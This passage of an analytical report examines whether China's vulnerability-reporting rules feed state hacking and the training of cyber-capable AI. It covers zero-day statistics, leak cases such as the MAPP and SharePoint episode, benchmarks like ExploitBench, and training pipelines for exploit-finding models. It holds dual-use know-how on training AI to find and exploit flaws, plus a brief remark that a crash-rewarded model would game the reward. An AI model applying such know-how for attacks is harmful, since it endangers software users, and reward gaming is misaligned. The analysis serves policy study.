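Even a clear rise in Chinese zero-days after September 2021 would have several possible causes. One is better detection, which can raise the count even if the number of attacks stays the same. Analysts also revise the totals as they learn of older cases. Google first reported 75 zero-days for 2024 and now counts 78.

Attackers have also changed their targets. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in security appliances and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls between an organisation's network and the internet. Most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers, so an intruder can stay hidden for a long time. Chinese groups specialise in attacking these devices, and they have more targets as companies install more of them, whatever Beijing's reporting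 rules require.

The trend towards zero-days goes well beyond China. According to Risky Business, a joint advisory by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) found that more than half of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited most often in 2023 had started as zero-days. This had not been true in earlier years.

Commercial spyware sellers complicate the counts further. They find or buy flaws and sell governments the means to use them, so a state can expand its hacking without collecting any vulnerability reports. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* attributes 18 of that year's zero-days to these sellers and 15 to state espionage groups. Both figures include likely cases. When a government switches from its own exploits to a seller's, the count for its hackers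 falls even if it spies as much as before.

Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, ten of them to Chinese groups. If analysts traced five of the other 48 to Chinese groups, the Chinese total would rise by half without any change in what Chinese hackers did.

China's hackers also have other sources of zero-days. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Chinese system for developing them includes industry, academia and government. Theft may be another source. In a 2025 campaign that Google linked to Chinese spies, the intruders targeted technology companies' internal material, possibly including source code and development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that the intruders could search this material for new flaws in the companies' products. A zero-day found this way would look the same in the yearly counts as one taken from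 a ministry's database.

### What would count as proof

The clearest proof that China uses reported flaws in attacks would be a state group exploiting a flaw after a dated report to the ministry but before the patch, with some sign that the group had not found the flaw independently. One such sign would be an exploit that repeated an odd mistake or unusual code from the report.

A pattern across many flaws could also be convincing. A foreign vendor that files reports in China knows which flaws it reported and when. It could check whether attackers used those flaws before they were patched more often than similar flaws in products it does not sell there. One vendor might have records of too few attacks to tell, but several could pool their records.

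No published case meets this standard for a report filed under the 2021 regulations. The closest cases come from the Tianfu Cup. The government picked up the iPhone exploit from the first contest within a day, according to The World (2024), but the regulations did not yet exist.

The Exchange flaw on Microsoft's list is more recent. Contestants demonstrated it on 16 or 17 October 2021, and Microsoft saw attackers using it on 21 October, before the patch came out in November. The police ministry had probably received the details by the 21st, because contestants must report dangerous flaws to it. The industry ministry might have had them too, since a vendor that learned of the flaw on 17 October would have had to report it by the 19th, but Dakota Cary doubts that Microsoft files such reports. The contestants, their employers and the organisers also knew about the flaw. Microsoft attributes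 the attack to a Chinese state group but does not name the group.

In chat records leaked on GitHub, employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup hacking contest, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the records, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. Risky Business' *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* reports that i-Soon's staff believed provincial security agencies passed the exploits on to contractors.

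In March 2025, US authorities charged several i-Soon employees with carrying out attacks for Chinese intelligence agencies. China rejects the allegations. The chats are better evidence than the yearly counts because they come from people who did this work and wanted the exploits. They show that i-Soon's staff thought the supply existed, but they don't show that the company received and used a particular flaw. The contest results described in the chats are a small and unusual part of what the state collects. It is uncertain whether the far more numerous reports from vendors are passed on in the same way.

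### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

Another suspected leak involved the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft privately tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the start. Its members included Chinese companies.

In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. The organisers gave Microsoft the details. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, told The Register that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later traced the earliest attempted attacks to 7 July and released patches on 8 July. The patches were incomplete and attackers soon got around them, so Microsoft issued emergency fixes later that month.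 Microsoft blamed the attacks on two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China.

Researchers quickly suspected a leak from MAPP. Security Conversations' *Rethinking APT Attribution* (2025), a podcast episode with Cary as its guest, discussed the suspicion on 1 August. The dates are consistent with a leak from a MAPP member. They rule out the common explanation that attackers worked out the flaw by studying the patches, because the attacks on 7 July came a day before the patches were released. The attackers could still have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone else who knew about the contest entry. Attacks after 8 July could have happened without a leak, because the incomplete patches were by then available to study.

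Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped sending exploit code to MAPP members in countries that make companies report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those members would instead get a general description when the patch came out. The policy depends on a country's law, so Microsoft did not have to prove that any particular company had leaked.

The Chinese regulations do not require a security company to report a flaw in Microsoft's product unless the company's own product contains the same component. But a company that also supplies the intelligence ministry's database has a yearly quota to fill, and a MAPP warning could help fill it. If that happened, Microsoft's warnings reached Chinese intelligence through commercial incentives rather than the reporting duty. Microsoft's response also hurts China, because Chinese security companies now have less time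 to protect their customers.

### How quickly attackers use published flaws

An attack that exploits a vulnerability before its publication suggests that the attacker had private knowledge, because after publication anyone can study the announcement and the patch. Attackers now exploit published vulnerabilities so quickly that investigators need to know the hour of each event, not just the date.

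In 2022, Microsoft found that exploits became available an average of 14 days after a flaw was disclosed. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that, of the flaws attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, they used 88% within 48 hours of disclosure. Chinese groups exploited React2Shell, a critical flaw, in less than a day. When Searchlight Cyber announced a serious WordPress flaw in July 2026, demonstration exploits appeared within hours of the patch, and attacks began in less than two days.

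Chinese groups may also have become better at sharing exploits. Charrier and colleagues see separate groups exploiting the same flaw soon after its publication, and conclude that the groups are probably developing exploits faster and passing them around. Organised groups could move this quickly without secret vulnerability reports.

InternetUA reports that Google's incident responders found exploitation now begins an average of seven days before the patch. A few very early attacks can produce that average even if most flaws are not zero-days. For example, if attackers start on nine flaws one day after the patch and on a tenth 79 days before it, the average is seven days before the patch. The 88% figure leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacks.

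### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. In August 2026, researchers at a Californian security company used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in it, according to InternetUA. The Hacker News' *PHP* credits OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif with finding and reporting two flaws, now known as PHP2Shell. Either could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server, even if the website's own code was secure.

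The researchers told PHP's developers and planned to publish on 22 October. Details leaked on 20 October, and the developers released an emergency fix the next day. *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) reports that governments and companies from Tokyo to Helsinki took banking, airline, rail and tax services offline as a precaution, and that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of hacking attempts.

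Accounts of the first attack differ. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that a network of decoy servers received its first suspicious request late on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. About two hours after the fix, the servers received a different kind of request, which showed signs of coming from a purpose-built tool.

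If the attempts on 17 October were real attacks on these flaws, someone knew of the flaws before the public did. That person might have heard about them from somebody involved in the disclosure, or found them independently with an AI model, as the researchers had. Either would explain the attempts without anyone having read a government database. The requests might also have been ordinary probes that only looked like the later exploits. A decoy records only what an attacker sends, so its records can't show whether the sender knew of the flaws.

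Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. The security company GreyNoise had confirmed at least six successes by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company, Dream, described a campaign against firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that compromised 24 of them, including two that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation.

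Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese actor because of the language, hacking tools and AI models it found. The AI models are weak evidence, since people anywhere can use DeepSeek or Kimi, but an outside expert also thought the campaign resembled a known Chinese group's work. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix, and Dream thought the attackers had developed their exploit independently. Even if they worked for the state, they could have started from public information.

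### Patching in China and the United States

The PHP case also gives a rough comparison of how quickly the two countries repair their systems. The security company Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million servers it had earlier seen running vulnerable versions of PHP. By 27 October, six days after the fix, 26.2% of the servers in the United States had a fixed version, compared with 3.8% in China, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026). InternetUA's summary of Che's essay gives almost the same rates, more than a quarter and 4%, but attributes them to another company, Censys, and bases them on 14 million services.

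Slow administrators may be only part of the reason for this large gap. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. If Chinese websites run more of these old versions, more of their owners would have to move to a newer version, which can break a site, instead of installing a small update. Scans that read version numbers can also count servers as vulnerable when their owners have applied an unofficial fix or blocked the attack another way. A comparison limited to versions with an official fix would be fairer.

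Beijing says its disclosure rules exist to get vulnerabilities repaired quickly, but five years after they took effect, few Chinese servers had a fix for one of the year's most publicised flaws within a week. The rules deal mainly with what vendors do before a patch comes out, and have less influence on whether website owners install it. The low rate therefore shows that collecting reports early had not solved the problem of slow installation, but it does not show that the defensive purpose was a pretence.

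### AI as a source of flaws in 2026

Attackers can now use AI to find zero-days, which they could not do when Microsoft made its inference. In May 2026, Google identified the first case of hackers using AI to find a zero-day and develop an exploit for it, which they planned to use in mass attacks, according to TweakTown's *Google finds hackers using AI to discover and develop a zero-day exploit*. If criminals or spies can find flaws themselves with AI, a future rise in zero-day use by Chinese hackers will be even weaker evidence that they are getting them from vulnerability reports.

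Most published accounts of Chinese AI use concern other stages of an attack. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses SilkParasite, a group that spied on governments in Central Asia and used AI to build up its stock of malware. The security firm Bitdefender linked the group to China with medium confidence. Attackers use malware to control a computer after they break in, so a group can write it with AI and still get its vulnerabilities from a contractor, a public notice or a ministry. Investigators would have to trace how the group got the vulnerability to connect such an operation to the reporting rules.

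## Whether secret vulnerabilities would help train a cyber-capable AI

Developers teach a model to find software flaws in up to three stages. They first train it on a very large collection of text and code. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as past flaws and their fixes. Finally, they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. A government could add secret vulnerability reports at any stage, but it would gain an advantage only if the model could not learn the same things from public records, open-source fixes and planted bugs.

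Secrecy matters less for training than for attack. A zero-day loses much of its value to an attacker once the vendor patches it, but a model can learn as much from a flaw patched last year as from one that is still unpatched. Secret reports are more likely to help because they are detailed than because they are secret. China's industry ministry asks vendors exactly how to trigger a flaw, whereas public CVE records often contain only a short description.

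### How CyberGym and ExploitBench use public flaws

Researchers measure the effect of training with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *CyberGym* from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. For each flaw, they found the fix in the project's history and kept the code from before and after it. They then used an AI model to turn the programmer's note about the fix into a short description of the flaw. The model being tested gets this description and the old code, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

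In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best score, 22.0%. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai reported 84.5% for its GLM-5.3. Reproducing a known flaw from a description is easier than finding an unknown one, but the two skills overlap. During work on the benchmark, Wang and colleagues' AI agents also found 34 flaws that nobody had reported.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can go beyond causing a crash and build a working exploit. It uses 41 public flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the patch and a description of each flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score depends on how many of 16 steps it completes, from running the faulty code, through reading and changing memory, to running the attacker's own instructions. Eight publicly available models often caused crashes, but GPT-5.5 was the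 only one of them to reach the top step, on one flaw and with the help of its developer's own software. Mythos Preview reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Any developer can build training tasks from publicly disclosed flaws. *ExploitGym* (2026) already offers 898 exploit-writing tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. However, a model tested on public flaws may have seen the answers during training. Wang and colleagues checked for this with 139 recent flaws and found no strong effect, but a government with a few hundred secret flaws could be more confident that its test was fair. That would help the government measure a model's skill, but would not directly improve that skill.

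### General training on code

Mythos Preview is the best example of how much a model can learn without special training. Mosk reports that Anthropic attributes the model's skill at finding flaws to general ability, though this is a developer's description of its own product. The claim also doesn't mean that the model had never seen a vulnerability, since any large collection of public code and text includes patches, security notices and discussions of past attacks.

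Even so, it counts against the idea that a state needs a secret store of flaws to build such a model. At this stage of training, a few thousand secret reports would be a tiny addition to trillions of words. A government that wanted to improve a model's general understanding of code would do better to spend its money on computing power, engineers and ordinary software.

### Fine-tuning on past flaws and planted bugs

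Older fine-tuning experiments trained models to tell faulty individual functions from correct ones. This skill transfers poorly to whole programs. Newer experiments train models on trajectories, which are records of everything a model did during an attempt, including the files it read, the commands it ran and the ideas it abandoned. Usually a teacher model makes many attempts, a program checks which ones succeeded, and the developer trains a second model on the successful trajectories.

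Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, trained a model using public flaws from OSS-Fuzz and ordinary CVE records. They gave GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, written advice on how to analyse a program. They then used its successful attempts to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, above the 43.3% that GLM-5.2 scored without the advice. Some of the gain may come from overlap between the training and test data, because both draw on OSS-Fuzz.

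*CVE-Factory* (2026) provides evidence that real flaws are valuable for training. It turned more than 1,000 public CVE records into runnable tasks, and training on them improved a smaller Qwen model far more than an equal amount of data from another task collection, SETA. The training tasks used only Python, JavaScript and Go, but the model also improved in C, where it went from solving no tasks to six.

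A developer that runs out of real flaws can plant new ones. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (*CyberForge*, 2026) had AI agents weaken security checks in working programs, for example by removing a limit on the length of an input. They kept a planted flaw only if the program still passed its normal tests and a specially made input triggered the flaw in the altered version but not the original. This produced 1,034 flaws in 80 projects. Training on records of work on these flaws helped all three models they tried.

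| Training data | Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public flaws (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5 | CyberGym, reproducing flaws | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| Public CVE records (*CVE-Factory*) | Qwen3-32B | LiveCVEBench | 5.3% | 35.8% |
| Planted flaws (Lbath and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B | SEC-bench, repairing flaws | 58.0% | 72.7% |

The rows use different tests and models, so their gains don't show which kind of data is best. The planted-flaw result is the least certain guide to attack skill because it measures repair and comes from a benchmark of only 150 tasks. Its gain of 14.7 points amounts to 22 more repaired flaws, and the smallest gain in the study, 3.3 points, amounts to five more.

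Lbath and colleagues regard the shortage of training data as the main obstacle, and note that earlier collections could grow only as fast as people found and disclosed flaws. A government with secret reports would be less constrained by this, but so would anyone else who trained on deliberately planted flaws. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), 2,500 artificial examples raised the accuracy of a small flaw detector from 76.7% to 87.4%, although the detector was performing the older task of classifying code.

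Secret reports could still help a state plant better artificial bugs for training. Such bugs may lack the variety of mistakes that programmers make. *GraftyVul* (2026) describes a system that models new flaws on real findings from industry and produces a working exploit for each. A state could use such a system to turn one secret report into many training tasks. Its rivals could do the same with public reports, so secret reports would give it an advantage only if they contained kinds of flaws missing from the public ones.

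### Reinforcement learning with a crash as the reward

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of how Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trains a model to trigger flaws. The model gets a program's source code, a runnable copy and a description of one flaw taken from OSS-Fuzz. It can run the program, inspect its memory and try different inputs. It earns a reward only if the program crashes in the right function with the right type of error. Xiaomi checks both because a large program can crash in dozens of ways, and a model rewarded for any crash would learn to find the easiest one.

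The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and training compares them with one another. In a basic version of the method, the score of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average reward:

A_i = R_i − average(R)

Suppose four of the 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

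A flaw that is valuable to a spy may be useless for this kind of training because the current model never manages to exploit it. The developer could reward smaller steps, such as those in ExploitBench, or start with easier flaws. Either way, the developer needs many tasks that the model sometimes solves, and OSS-Fuzz provides them.

To turn a vulnerability report into a training task, a developer also needs a copy of the program that it can run thousands of times and an automatic way to check whether the AI succeeded. Both are often available for open-source software. For a router or an industrial controller, a state laboratory might first have to extract the device's software and imitate its hardware. Secret reports could be most useful for such products, because little of their code or technical detail is public, but these reports would also take the most work to convert.

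Only 4% of the tasks in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning concerned cybersecurity. Each training step covered 1,568 tasks, so if the mix stayed constant, each step included about 63 security tasks and about 1,000 attempts at them in total.

Z.ai also achieved a large gain at this stage. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3, although both versions share the same underlying model from the first stage of training, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Accounts differ on how deliberate this was. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated security model and calls its cyber skills "emergent". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company specifically had it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both could be true if security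 was a small part of a broad training programme, as at Xiaomi. Axios does not identify the source of the practice tasks, so its account doesn't show whether Z.ai used secret reports.

### How large a secret supply might be

At the rate Epoch AI counted in 2026, about 116,000 CVE records appear each year. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many of the reports it receives never become public, but a few assumptions give a sense of scale.

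| Assumption | Secret reports per year | Compared with public CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese vendors hold back one flaw for each one they published in mid-2026 | About 740 | 0.6% |
| Security companies meet the intelligence ministry's minimum quotas exactly, and nobody publishes any of these flaws | 1,955 | 1.7% |
| AI increases that supply tenfold | 19,550 | 17% |

The first row uses Mosk's average of 61.5 records a month from Chinese vendors, and the second uses the quotas that Cary and Del Rosso added up. The second row probably overstates how many flaws stay secret, since many of those that companies submit will later appear in a vendor's patch.

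Most CVE records lack a working trigger, so it is fairer to the training claim to compare secret reports with records that have one. Wang and colleagues count more than 13,000 vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz, each with an input that causes the crash. (Xiaomi refers to tens of thousands of confirmed cases.) If a state could turn half of its secret reports into training tasks, it would gain about 980 tasks a year in the second row, or 7.5% of the 13,000, and about 9,800 in the third row, or 75%.

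The secret supply is large only under the third assumption, which requires AI that already finds large numbers of flaws. A state with such a model could use those flaws to train its next one, but it could find them without a reporting law by running the model on open-source code. According to the policy group Aspen Digital, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and by 22 May 2026 had found 23,019 possible flaws and confirmed 1,587 of them as real and of high or critical severity.

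### The value of exploit chains and expert records

Counting reports treats a short notice about a crash as equal to a complete attack on an iPhone. The case for secret data is stronger for the rarest material, especially exploit chains, which combine several flaws because each gives only part of the access needed. Public collections contain many crashes but far fewer finished attacks on well-protected products. Early ExploitBench results suggest that this shortage matters, since most public models could cause a crash but could not turn it into control of the program.

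An experiment with hacking puzzles also suggests that a few good records can replace many poor ones. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained models on 486 records of a model's successful attempts at real, running puzzles. These models did about as well as models trained on 9,464 artificial records, in which another model had generated the computer's responses. The largest model's score rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, improving almost steadily as the number of records grew.

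If each secret report were worth 19 OSS-Fuzz flaws, the 1,955 reports in the middle estimate would be worth about 37,000, almost three times the OSS-Fuzz total. The 19-to-1 ratio is probably far too high, because the CTF-Dojo experiment compared real runs with imagined ones, and a developer can also get real runs from OSS-Fuzz flaws. A full exploit chain for a phone might still be worth many simple crashes, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

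Developers can also get more out of the tasks they have. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), using three artificial records for each puzzle instead of one raised a model's score from 5.7% to 9.9%. With written advice from Yang and colleagues, GLM-5.2 solved 46.5% of tasks in 15 minutes each, compared with 43.3% in an hour each without it, or about four times as many successful records for the same running time. As models improve, they can produce more of the expert records that used to be scarce, but not yet for attacks beyond their ability.

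A reporting law is also a poor way to collect records of how experts work. A vendor's report explains how to trigger the flaw and may include an exploit, but it usually leaves out the days of failed attempts that a model could learn from. Records of those attempts stay on the researcher's computer. A government that wanted such records could record its own hackers, pay contractors for their logs, or save what people do on cyber ranges. Hacking contests such as the Tianfu Cup would provide finished exploit chains. All of these sources could help a state train a model even without a general disclosure rule.

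### Chinese models as a check

If Chinese AI companies were training on secret reports, and the reports helped a great deal, their models should be better at cyber tasks than you would expect from their general ability. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested these models, which are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

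CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched the general ability of GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It was about six months behind the American models in general ability and four months in cybersecurity. This small difference is in the direction we would expect if secret vulnerabilities helped with training, but CAISI's individual scores do not show an unusual strength in cybersecurity.

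| CAISI test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 as a share of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 | 56% |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 69% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 101% |

GLM-5.2 came closest on science questions to Opus 4.8, which was then a recent public model from Anthropic. It was furthest behind on writing exploits, the skill that secret reports should help most. Percentages from different tests are only roughly comparable, because the last points on an easy test can be harder to gain than the first points on a difficult one.

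The British results are also mixed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack against a company network. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not a leader in cybersecurity even at release. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's general lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek therefore also looks slightly closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks than in general, but the institutes use different tests, which alone could explain the three-month difference.

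CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen for its own report, including a cyber test. A company's own figures can therefore make its models look closer to the American ones than they are. Press reports can have the same effect. For example, Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos" at finding bugs, based mainly on a test by the security company Semgrep. That test covered one type of web flaw and compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, not with Mythos.

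Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was better than GLM-5.2 but had the same weakness in exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

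The most useful outside test of GLM-5.3 is by the security research company Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. In Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 has the same weakness as the earlier models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its CyberGym score as 84.5%, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, far below Mythos 5's 78.0%. GLM-5.3 also scored much higher than GLM-5.2 on general coding, so better coding may explain part of its progress in cybersecurity.

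In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. That puts Moonshot about four months behind, and AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July. Chinese and American models are both improving quickly, and there has been no sudden leap that would take a secret source of data to explain.

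This check is weak, mainly because the models companies give away need not resemble those a state builds for itself. The intelligence ministry could train a model on its reports without ever releasing it or sharing the data with Z.ai or Moonshot. It could start from a public model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and add its own fine-tuning, which would cost far less than building one from scratch. The benchmarks might also miss the benefit, because a model trained on secret flaws in firewalls and industrial controllers might be excellent at attacking those products but no better than before at attacking V8.

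Other differences between the companies could also hide an advantage from secret reports or look like one. Chinese developers have been accused of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Since American models often refuse to write exploits, distillation would pass on less of that skill, which might explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at it. If so, the Chinese models could have benefited somewhat from secret reports and still scored lower.

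The committee's report also has an annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Ties between the two would make it easier to share secret vulnerabilities but would not show that anyone had done so.

### Government programmes to automate hacking

Governments were trying to automate the search for flaws before modern language models existed. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems attacked and repaired programs without human help. China had held at least seven of its Robot Hacking Games by 2021, and its military was playing a growing role in hosting them, as Cary describes.

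These contests show that both governments wanted automated hacking, but the contests didn't depend on secret flaws in real products. DARPA's organisers wrote special programs for the 2016 contest and planted flaws in them. For its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, they planted flaws in real open-source software and required the finalists to publish their systems. That contest ended in August 2025. A contest organiser could save the competitors' working records and train a model on them. Those records would be another source of data separate from the reports that vendors must file.

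There is direct evidence of government researchers training AI on vulnerability data, but the known examples use public or artificial data. Several CyberForge researchers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that also houses CAISI. The team trained its models on deliberately planted flaws, released the data, and said it aimed to help defenders. In China, the lead researcher on CyberFactory works at Beihang University, which belongs to the industry ministry that collects vendors' vulnerability reports. That team also included researchers from other institutions, some abroad, and trained its model on publicly known flaws.

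So far, no known contract, technical paper or testimony shows a government training a model on secret vulnerability reports. The Beihang work is not evidence that the ministry refrains from doing so, because Yang and colleagues published their training data, which a team with access to secret reports could hardly have done.

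## When keeping a vulnerability secret pays, before and after AI

An agency that learns of a flaw, from a vendor's report or its own search, can use it or have it fixed. The American review board weighs that choice without quantifying it. Even a rough numerical model shows how much the choice depends on the rediscovery rate, and therefore on how many others have AI that finds flaws.

### The condition for retention

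Suppose an agency knows of one flaw in software that its own country also uses. If the agency discloses the flaw, it gets patched, and the agency gains and loses nothing more. The outcome of keeping the flaw secret depends on six quantities. The amounts in the table are hypothetical.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Yearly value of using the secret flaw, beyond what the agency could do with a published one | $10 million |
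| r | Rediscovery rate: the chance per year that someone else finds the flaw | Varies |
| p | Chance per year that the flaw disappears anyway, for instance because the vendor rewrites that part of the program | 5% |
| a | Chance that the new finder attacks the agency's own country instead of reporting the flaw | 20% |
| H | Harm from such an attack that earlier disclosure would have prevented | $500 million |
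| C | One-off cost of turning the flaw into a working exploit | $2 million |

Assume that the flaw stops being useful once anyone else finds it. The agency then loses it at a combined rate of r + p a year, so it can expect to keep the flaw for 1/(r + p) years and to gain v/(r + p) from it. The chance that a rediscovery ends this period, and not an accidental fix, is r/(r + p). A share a of rediscoveries leads to an attack that costs H. Retention therefore pays if

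v/(r + p) > raH/(r + p) + C

Multiplying both sides by r + p gives a simpler condition:

v > raH + (r + p)C

The left side is the yearly benefit of keeping the flaw secret. On the right, raH is the expected yearly harm, and (r + p)C spreads the cost of the exploit over the flaw's expected life. The chance of an accidental fix, p, multiplies only C because such a fix ends the danger along with the benefit. It therefore counts against keeping the flaw secret only if the exploit was expensive.

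With a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the right side comes to $5.9 million, so the agency should keep secret a flaw that earns $10 million. It should disclose the flaw if the rate is above the break-even point of 9.7%.

The condition leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue reached criminals. Theft has the same effect as rediscovery by someone who is almost certain to attack. In the example, a 2% yearly chance of theft would add $10 million to the expected harm, which is enough on its own to rule out keeping the vulnerability secret.

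### Two estimates from 2017

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years. Then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it separately within days of each other. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how common such coincidences are.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The group finds flaws and writes exploits, and they treated it as a stand-in for a state's hackers. They measured the share of the group's stock that other people found and made public each year, removing those flaws before the next year's count. The median share was about 5.7%. It was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 40% for all 14 years taken as one period. They estimated that exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

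*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software projects' records to measure how often at least two separate parties reported the same flaw. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws had a second finder on record, but those records are poor. They list only one finder even for Heartbleed, which had more than one.

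These are the revised figures from October 2017. In the original July version, Herr and colleagues reported a yearly rediscovery rate that reached 19.6% in 2016. They later found that some apparent duplicates came from Google's automatic testing software finding the same flaw twice, or from one person reporting it twice. The revision also dropped a thought experiment in which rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government accounted for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year.

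### Why the estimates differ

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Ablon and Bogart's group chose flaws that it could turn into exploits and often found them by reading code closely. The flaws in *Taking Stock* had all reached a vendor, so they probably include more that are easy to find. Herr and colleagues cite figures from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd that support this explanation. Finders duplicated one another on 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% in the next tier.

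The studies also measured different events. Ablon and Bogart followed secret flaws for years until someone else made them public. Herr and colleagues could detect a rediscovery only if it was reported in the short time between the first report and the patch, because nobody has much reason to report a flaw that already has a fix. In the Android and Chrome data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The rediscovery rate might have kept rising if the vendors had left the flaws unpatched.

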